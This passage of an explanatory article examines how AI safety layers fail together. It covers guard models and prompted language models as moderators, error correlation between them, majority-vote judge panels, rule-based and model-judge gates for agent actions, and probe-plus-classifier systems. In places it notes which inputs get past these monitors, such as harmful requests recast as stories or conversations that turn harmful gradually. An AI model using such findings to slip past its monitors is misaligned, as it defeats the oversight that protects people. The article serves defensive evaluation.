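BELLS-O avoids borderline messages, but Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, draws on existing collections that include harder cases, such as harmless requests that sound dangerous and insults that contain no slurs. Hu ran six generalist models and four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of six collections, half of them harmful.

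| System | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six generalists, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards had fewer false alarms than the average generalist, but the generalists varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 82% of the harmless items, and without it the generalists' average falls to about 23%. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 11% but missed half of the harmful items, much like ShieldGemma. WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage on one collection because their training data overlapped with it.

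The six generalists are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Two newer commercial models have error patterns more like those of the guards. Across these collections and a seventh on moral judgments, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. The contrast between generalists that flag too much and guards that miss too much may therefore apply mainly to small, older generalists.

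The last column measures *calibration*, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model makes 100 decisions with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. Expected calibration error sorts the decisions into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

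Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence. All six generalists were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B's error was 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged most harmless items with high confidence.

Hu corrected the overconfidence with a method called temperature scaling. If p is the probability that a model gives to "flag", the corrected probability is

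$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}},\qquad z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each model has a single temperature T, fitted on items set aside for this. For Gemma-2-9B it was about 6.2, which turns a probability of 99.9% into about 75%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. But dividing z by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so all the verdicts stay the same, including the misses and false alarms.

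Calibration still matters when an operator averages two models' probabilities, as in the teapot example, because an overconfident general model would outweigh a well-calibrated guard model too often.

An operator can also use a model's confidence to choose which messages a person should review, but only if the model is less confident on the messages it gets wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling cannot reduce these error rates further because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

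Hu's paper reports only separate rates for each model, but Hu also published every model's classification of every item, so readers can count the misses that a guard model and a general model share on these collections.

### Finance, medicine and law

Harmful requests in professional fields can look harmless to a non-expert. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with misleading accounts. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model on such material and tested it on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law.

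On requests, ExpGuard had an F1 score of 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, 71.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5% and caught almost no harmful requests. When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without the professional examples, its score fell to 85.3%. Those examples account for most of its lead over WildGuard, though the test items came from the same process as the training data.

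Some guards did not have this weakness. WildGuard averaged 84.2% on six general benchmarks, almost the same as its score on the professional requests, while ShieldGemma averaged 68.4% on those benchmarks. A guard's results on everyday messages are a poor guide to its performance in a specialist field.

The main comparison includes no prompted generalist, so it can't show whether one would catch what the guards miss. The test would also favour generalists if it included them, because three general language models labelled the examples, and the researchers kept an example only if at least two agreed on the exact category. Any misunderstanding those models shared would appear in the benchmark as the correct answer. Bank professionals among the researchers checked the finance labels and largely agreed with them, but no experts checked the labels for medicine and law.

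Choi and colleagues also found signs that content guards react to the form of a request. Llama Guard 3 and some versions of Aegis flagged more of the harmful professional requests after the researchers disguised them as jailbreaks. Because the disguise did not make the requests more harmful, the researchers suspect that the guards failed to detect the harmful meaning of the originals but detected the attack in the disguised versions. This extends the evidence about form beyond the dedicated attack detectors in BELLS-O, although the researchers did not test disguised harmless requests.

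### Conditions missing from the tests

None of these benchmarks measures performance on ordinary traffic in a working service. BELLS-O and Safety-Flag use single exchanges, so they do not test attacks that unfold over a conversation, and the exchanges are mostly in English. BELLS-O also leaves out AI agents that take actions and attacks refined by trial and error against a particular model. It ran the generalists with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, to limit cost and delay. The newest generalist it tested dates from March 2026.

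BELLS-O has only 300 harmless messages, which limits what it can show about false alarms. A system that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, that would mean up to 129 false alarms, more than the 100 harmful messages. Two moderators with a recorded rate of zero could therefore differ widely in how many harmless messages they block, and the test cannot show whether they would block the same ones.

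## How shared errors change the risk left by a combination

An operator who runs two moderators together wants to know how many harmful messages will get past both. Running both is an example of what safety engineers call *defence in depth*, which means using several protections against the same harm so that one can stop what another lets through. How well this works depends on how often the protections fail together.

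*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case out of ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than one technique that fails 1% of the time. The paper also compares seven approaches to making AI systems safe and tentatively concludes that many of their weaknesses are shared. The analysis is theoretical, so it gives no failure rates for these approaches.

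### The joint miss rate of two layers

Classifiers usually fall between these extremes, and the error correlation φ shows where. Applied to misses, the earlier formula for joint errors gives the joint miss rate of two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful messages:

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the earlier worked example, each layer misses 10% of harmful messages and φ = 0.33, so both layers miss 4% of them, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The second layer therefore misses 40% of the harmful messages that get past the first, compared with 10% of harmful messages overall.

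Assuming independence is a bigger mistake when the layers are good:

| Misses by each layer | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if φ = 0.33 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.34% | 34 |

When both miss rates fall tenfold, their product falls a hundredfold, but the term with φ falls only about tenfold. The table holds φ fixed, though improving a real layer might change it.

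### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Early calculations of the benefit assumed that separately written versions would fail independently.

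*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

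Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Shared teaching at one university does not explain the result, because the common faults the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities. One fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task they had found hardest.

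*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that groups of three programs voting by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular group will be more reliable than a single program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average. A group of three failed on 131 on average, but would have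 failed on fewer than one if failures were independent. More than two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from problems in the specification, but Ron and colleagues used the same specification and traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of it. An unclear moderation policy could likewise cause shared errors in two classifiers built to apply it.

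### Why independent development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already given a mathematical reason to expect shared failures. In its model, writing a program is like drawing one at random from all the programs developers might write. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on it. This is the same idea as item difficulty for classifiers.

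Two programs drawn separately fail independently on any particular input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of these squares:

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than you would expect from their average failure rates, even if their developers never influenced each other. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

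Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs (0.58% squared), but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula of this kind for one AI system that writes code and another that checks it. For two classifiers it becomes

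$$P(\text{both miss})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance measures whether the same messages tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if messages that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail on the same message less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of the harmful messages are open threats and half are coded ones. Models A and B each miss 2% of the open threats and 18% of the coded ones, so each misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each type, they both miss

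$$\tfrac12(0.02^2+0.18^2)=1.64\%.$$

Now suppose model B has the opposite weakness, missing 18% of the open threats and 2% of the coded ones. It still misses 10% overall, but the joint rate is

$$\tfrac12(0.02\times0.18+0.18\times0.02)=0.36\%,$$

which is below the 1% that independence predicts.

Broad differences in difficulty have a fairly small effect. One type is nine times as hard as the other, but φ is only 0.07 when the models share a weakness. Difficulty has to be more concentrated to produce the 4% in the worked example. For example, the result would be 4% if a quarter of harmful messages each had a 40% chance of getting past any given layer and every layer caught the rest.

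The same 4% could also arise if about 3.6% of harmful messages got past every possible layer, and each layer independently missed about 6.7% of the others. The two cases are identical with two layers, but with ten, the joint miss rate falls to about 0.003% in the earlier case and only to about 3.6% in this one. The correlation between pairs of layers therefore does not show how much a third or tenth layer would help.

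The model also gives some support for mixing methods. For every message, θ_Aθ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so a random pair with one model of each kind has a joint miss rate no higher than the average of the rates for the two same-method pairs. A mixed pair can still be worse than the better same-method pair. If A's models miss 2% of every type of message and B's miss 20%, two A models jointly miss 0.04%, while a mixed pair jointly misses 0.4%.

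These results assume that two models are independent once the message is known. A specialist built on the generalist's base model may break this assumption, since both can inherit the same chance weakness. Ghanem argues that sharing a base model also undermines the usual checks for independence. One engineering standard for software verification requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same language model. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the model's verdict before making a judgment.

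### Four ways to combine verdicts

When a system flags a message if either layer does, the remaining risk is the joint miss rate. Other rules for combining the layers depend on the overlap in different ways. The layers' false-alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, and f₁₂ is the share of harmless messages that both flag.

| Rule for two layers | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either layer flags | p₁₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂ |
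| Flag only if both layers flag | p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂ | f₁₂ |

Under the either-flags rule, shared misses raise the risk, but shared false alarms reduce the number of harmless messages flagged. Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones. If the misses are independent and the false alarms are identical, the pair misses 1% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones. If the misses are identical and the false alarms are independent, the pair misses 10% and flags 19%, which is worse than using one layer alone.

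When both kinds of error are correlated, whether a pair of models does better than one with independent errors depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among 10,000 messages of which 1% are harmful, a pair with a φ of 0.33 for both kinds of error lets through 4 harmful messages and blocks 1,584 harmless ones, while a pair with independent errors lets through 1 and blocks 1,881. An operator would prefer independent errors only if they would accept more than 99 false alarms to avoid one miss.

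A majority vote needs at least three layers. Averaging needs comparable scores from the layers instead of yes-or-no outputs, as in the earlier teapot example.

The rules flag different numbers of harmless messages, so comparing them takes some care. The next table assumes that each layer gives every message a score, that the scores for harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, and that all pairs of layers are equally correlated. At the starting threshold, each layer has 10% misses and 10% false alarms. φ is 0.33 for both kinds of error, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 between the scores. The last two columns adjust the thresholds so that each system flags 10% of harmless messages.

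| Rule | Misses, starting threshold | False alarms, starting threshold | Misses at 10% false alarms | Same, if layers are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two flags | 4% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Both of two flag | 16% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of two scores | 8% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 7% | 7% | 5% | 0.6% |

At the starting threshold, the either-flags rule misses a quarter as many harmful messages as the both-flag rule, but at the same false-alarm rate they miss practically the same number. A single layer could also catch more harmful messages by flagging more messages overall. If it flagged 16% of harmless messages, it would miss about 6% of harmful ones, so only about a third of the pair's reduction in the miss rate, from 10% to 4%, comes from having a second layer.

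The two rules perform equally well in the example because misses and false alarms are equally correlated between the layers. If the layers share many false alarms but few misses, the either-flags rule is better. If they share many misses but few false alarms, requiring both flags is better, since the second layer then removes false alarms while adding few misses.

A majority vote also depends on how errors are shared among all three layers. If each layer misses 10% and each pair shares 4%, the vote misses

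$$3(0.04)-2p_{123},$$

where p₁₂₃ is the share that all three miss. This can be anywhere from 0% to 4%, so the vote can miss anywhere from 4% to 12%. At the upper end, the vote is worse than one layer alone, because two wrong layers often outvote the one that is right. Littlewood and Miller likewise found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three vote.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

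Researchers often summarise a group's shared errors as an effective number of independent members. They have applied one such count, from survey statistics, to panels of language models that judge other models' answers. If k judges have the same error rate and every pair has error correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent judges. The panel therefore gives as precise an average as

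$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join, the count cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated this for nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the most common answer from 100 people. The models' error correlation averaged 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Five were already worth 1.96, and at that correlation no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

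The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the same models voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two related datasets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below the best model. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because Kohli identified it from its score on the same test. An operator choosing in advance might pick a weaker one.

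Hard or ambiguous pairs probably account for some of the correlation. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. Accounting for differences in difficulty between these groups in the simulation explained only 7% of the gap between the real and simulated votes, or 13.5% with ten finer groups. But sentences can be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement does not measure. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

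Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, averaging 0.206, between the errors of ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each. With that correlation, the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Ignoring this correlation can make people overconfident when they use a panel to compare two AI systems. In 28% of simulated comparisons on one type of question, a test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair of responses once did not.

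Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective count does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 and was equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, but it was right on 93.3% of 400 response pairs. A panel of 11 that combined stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its members made many more errors, and the panel was right on 91.5%.

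The order reversed on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage. The mixed panel was right on 71.3% and the panel of three strong models on 68.0%. Those three models averaged 71% individually, so their vote was slightly less accurate than their average member. This happens when two models often share an error that the third does not make. In both comparisons, the panels differed by only about seven to ten pairs, so the differences could be due to chance.

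The strong and weak models had an average error correlation (φ) of just 0.07. This is partly because their error rates differ, at about 11% for the strong models and 34% for the weak ones, which limits φ to roughly 0.5, but 0.07 is still far below that limit. A weaker model can therefore make quite different errors from a stronger one, but it needs the right combination rule to be useful, because a simple vote also counts its many extra errors.

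### Counting layers instead of judges

Judges usually vote, whereas an either-flags system fails only if every layer misses. Yang therefore proposes a different measure for safety layers, the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

$$n_{\text{mult}}=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}.$$

Here P_joint is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The formula gives the number of independent layers, each missing a share g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two independent layers that each miss 10% have a joint miss rate of 1%, so the formula gives ln 0.01/ln 0.1 = 2. In the worked example, where the joint miss rate is 4%, the two layers are equivalent to ln 0.04/ln 0.1 ≈ 1.4 independent layers.

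Under the formula for judges, this pair would count as 1.5 judges. The gap between the two counts widens as the layers improve. If each layer misses 1% and φ stays at 0.33, the pair still counts as 1.5 judges but is equivalent to only about 1.2 layers. The judge formula describes the precision of an average and does not depend on the error rate, so it is the wrong formula for estimating how much gets past a stack.

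The minimum of Yang's measure depends on the miss rates. Models A and B from the first example miss 15% and 5%. If A catches nothing that B misses, the joint miss rate is 5% and the pair is equivalent to 1.22 layers, even though A adds no protection. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each result. If the test contains no message that every layer misses, it gives only a lower bound on the equivalent number of layers.

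A system with a high count of equivalent layers can still be unsafe, because the count measures how independently the layers fail. An operator also needs the joint miss rate. Two independent layers that each miss 40% are equivalent to 2 layers and let 16% through, while the pair in the worked example is equivalent to 1.4 layers but lets 4% through. Estimates for actual safety stacks range from little more than one equivalent layer to about two, depending on the kinds of detector they combine.

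### When voting lost and when it helped

Two legal benchmarks had opposite results for majority voting. In one, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Three other models also beat the vote.

The benchmark's creators attribute this to correlated errors, because models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong option. Unequal accuracy is probably another reason. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and the vote gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest. It was still much more accurate than the typical model, as the average score was about 75%.

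At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the group had the knowledge to do far better. The questions had four options, so if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Voting worked better in a competition on Japanese law. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a majority vote among nine pairings of a model and a prompt, using models from three families. Each pairing received articles of the Civil Code and decided whether a statement followed from them. The individual pairings answered 80.2–84.9% of 258 questions correctly, and their majority vote answered 91.9% correctly.

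These voters were nearly equal in accuracy, so none lowered the vote's accuracy much. Their errors also differed somewhat. Pairs from different families disagreed on 17.5% of the questions, and pairs from the same family on 11.4%. The best vote among three prompts for a single model reached only 87.2% accuracy. Still, nine independent voters with these accuracies would have been right about 99% of the time.

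The 91.9% is somewhat optimistic, because Alshehri and colleagues searched for the best combination of nine on the same 258 questions. The vote was right on 93.9% of 82 new questions, so its accuracy held up, but they did not report the best single member's accuracy on them.

The same nine voters did worse together than Qwen3-235B alone on a related task in which the system first had to find the relevant articles. The vote was right on 71 of 82 questions, and Qwen3-235B was right on 75. The search also returned irrelevant articles. Alshehri and colleagues say that these led the weaker models to wrong answers, which then cancelled out correct answers from the stronger models in the vote.

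## What measured safety layers gain from combining unlike detectors

Few researchers have counted the misses that a safety system's layers share. Yang made the most detailed count, in a study of gates for AI agents. A gate checks each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. Other teams have combined probes with fine-tuned classifiers or prompted language models. Some of those pairs are closer to a specialist working with a generalist, but the teams mostly report how well the whole system did rather than which misses its parts shared.

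### Written rules and language-model judges

Yang ran five gates on 1,119 actions, each labelled with the verdict a gate should give (allow, warn or block). One gate consists of 174 hand-written rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four are general language models (three Claude models and GPT-5.5), each prompted to rate the action's risks and give a verdict. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions labelled "block".

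| Pair | Misses by each | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| The rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Each of these two judges missed 59 actions. The second judge caught almost 90% of harmful actions overall, but only about half of those the first judge missed. The rules caught 88% of one judge's misses, about the same as their overall rate of 87%.

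All six pairs of judges had significantly correlated misses, but none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rules did. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. When Yang added a model from DeepSeek, its misses correlated with those of the Claude models and GPT-5.5 about as strongly as the Claude models' misses correlated with one another.

Finding no significant correlation does not prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang decided in advance to call a pair independent only if the data showed that a miss by one layer at most doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs met this standard, mainly because so few actions got past both layers. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a miss by one layer multiplying the odds of a miss by the other by anything from one third to ten.

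Pooling the actions from three collections may also have hidden a weak association between the rules' misses and the judges' misses. Within the collections, the odds of the rules missing an action were an estimated 1.7 to 4.0 times as high when a judge had missed it, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 times in the pooled data. None of these associations was statistically significant, but the higher estimates are a reason not to treat the rules as fully independent of the judges.

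The rules also had an advantage on two of the collections, because their developers had tuned them on one and added new rules whenever an action in the other exposed a gap. On the third collection, which covers cloud services and similar systems that the rules were not written for, they missed 53% of the harmful actions. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions that the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

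The weakest result came from another team's collection of 558 risky commands, of which the rules missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On Yang's scale, judge-and-rules pairs fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. They still shared fewer misses, relative to what was possible, than pairs of judges did.

### Why a more accurate rule layer added nothing

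Yang also measured what each layer adds to a group of three Claude judges. All three failed to stop the same 32 harmful actions. The table shows how many of those each additional layer would stop.

| Layer added to three Claude judges | Its own miss rate | How many of the 32 it stops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 |
| The rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| The rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 28 |
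| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 is the most accurate layer in the table, but the rules stop more than twice as many of the 32 actions. GPT-5.5's accuracy comes largely from actions that the Claude judges also catch.

The extra pack cut the rules' misses by a fifth without stopping any more of the 32. It newly caught 15 harmful actions in the cloud collection, but all four judges already stopped every one of them. This shows that a layer's own score can improve a lot without making the whole system any safer. It doesn't show that better rules never help, because this was only one pack and nearly all of its effect was on one collection.

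The pack also made the rules look less independent of the judges. On the cloud collection, the correlation between them rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.08 and 0.27, although the number of joint misses stayed the same for every pair. The correlation rose because the pack removed misses that only the rules made, so shared misses became a larger part of the rules' remaining misses. An operator who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the pack had done harm.

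### When a gate refers an action to a person

The gates could also refer an action to a person for review. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the Claude judges and 3 for the rules. The table above treats a referral as a miss. If it counts as a catch instead, the comparison changes:

| | Referral counts as a miss | Referral counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
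| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Actions that all three Claude judges miss | 32 | 26 |
| Of those, how many GPT-5.5 stops | 13 | 21 |
| Of those, how many the rules stop | 28 | 22 |

GPT-5.5 looks like by far the most accurate judge, and adds about as much as the rules, when referrals count as catches. But it referred eight of the 21 actions it appears to stop, rather than stopping them. If referrals count as misses, its accuracy is ordinary and it adds less than half as much. Counting referrals as catches also makes its misses seem less correlated with those of the other judges, because it removes many of the misses they would otherwise share.

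Which count is right depends on what happens after the referral. If a reviewer reads every case and stops the harmful ones, the referral works as a catch. If the reviewer is overloaded and approves most cases, the referral is closer to a miss. Yang had no data on reviewers, so he reports both counts.

### How much difficulty explains

Yang estimated how much of the judges' excess joint misses comes from some actions being hard for any judge. For each pair, Yang sorted actions into difficulty bands, like those described earlier, by how many of the other layers missed them.

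| Layers used to measure difficulty | Share explained, referrals as catches | Share explained, referrals as misses |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The answer therefore ranges from about a third to nearly two-thirds. Adding the rules lowers it because the actions they miss are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model, so including them makes the measure less precise. Jo and colleagues found that results for multiple-choice questions similarly depended on which outside models were chosen. Yang's measure is also crude because two outside layers can sort actions into only three groups.

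As in the earlier example, the unexplained part may not reflect a shared weakness. Yang tested whether disguised commands were one such weakness. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges both missed the disguised ones less often than the others, whereas a shared weakness would have had the opposite effect. But the test was weak because very few disguised actions got past two judges.

### Rules are not a trained specialist

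The rules were not trained on labelled examples the way a classifier is. Developers usually build guard models on pretrained language models, so a guard has much more in common with a prompted judge than the rules do. Yang did not test a fine-tuned classifier.

The earlier results from BELLS-O suggest that the difference matters. From Yang's counts, the error overlap was 0.33 between the two Claude judges in the first table and 0.06 between one of those judges and the rules. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the overlap between a specialist and a generalist on harmful requests was 0.26 to 0.47. That is closer to the overlap between two judges than to the overlap between a judge and written rules, though the two studies used different material, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

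### A probe and a fine-tuned classifier

Anthropic has tested whether two trained detectors complement each other better when they work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three detectors for conversations that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One is a linear probe that reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. The other two are separate language models that read the conversation as text, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third as large or costly. All three drew on the same training data.

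The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. They then ran the detectors on about 7,000 conversations in which human testers had tried to get harmful help. The probe and the larger classifier were less alike in how they ranked these conversations from least to most suspicious than the two classifiers were. To combine two detectors, the researchers took a weighted average of their scores,

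$$z=\alpha z_1+(1-\alpha)z_2.$$

The probe and the larger classifier together let through the smallest share of harmful answers, far less than either did alone. Combining the two classifiers improved results only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight α for each pair on the same conversations they used to measure the result, so every combination looks somewhat better than it would on new data. Equal weights worked almost as well for combining the probe with the larger classifier, so this tuning probably explains little of that pair's gain.

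The ranking is weaker evidence, because two detectors could rank thousands of obvious cases differently and still miss the same few difficult ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many harmful conversations both detectors missed. It is also unclear why the probe differs, since it reads activations instead of text and those activations come from a different, larger model than the classifiers use.

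Both detectors in the best pair are specialists. The experiment therefore supports combining different detection methods, but it doesn't show whether a prompted generalist would complement the classifier equally well.

In Anthropic's production system, the probe screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated conversations were flagged.

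False alarms therefore affected at most 0.05% of this traffic. The number of misses is unknown because the traffic had no labels. The probe's clearest benefit in production was reduced computation. An earlier system, which screened with the smaller classifier, flagged even less traffic (0.036%) but needed about eight times as much computation for its safety checks.

### Probes backed by a prompted model

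*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest published match to a specialist backed by a generalist. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini models that received only a prompt, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the results for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the probe they selected for further tests.

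| Kind of input | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless longer conversations about security | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Very long harmless inputs | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| **Misses** | | |
| Short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long harmful inputs | 6.1% | 3.0% |
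| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Requests using known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Harmful requests rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Each detector is clearly better on some kinds of input, so combining them looks promising. A system that blocked whatever either one flagged would miss at most 2.4% of the known jailbreaks and at most 13.5% of the conversations that gradually become harmful. But Kramár and colleagues do not report how many inputs both detectors missed, even for the short harmful requests, where each missed 8.6%.

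The paper summarises the results as a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. By this measure, Flash had an error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. Another probe had an error of 2.50%, also higher than Flash's, although the text of the paper describes it as better than every language model.

The combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining requests to the language model. With Flash as the language model, the system had a lower error than either detector alone, and it could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the error rise again, which suggests that the probe correctly classified some requests that Flash would have got wrong.

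The size of this gain is uncertain because the error ranges of most versions overlap and the researchers found the best versions by trying many thresholds on the test data. They also give two figures for the share of requests the best version sends to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

Such a system can also miss harmful requests because the probe confidently passes them without sending them to the language model. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe confidently blocks 800, confidently passes 40 and sends 160 to the language model, which misses 32 of them. The system misses 72 in total, and it would still miss 40 with a perfect language model. An operator can reduce those 40 only by improving the probe or by sending more requests to the language model.

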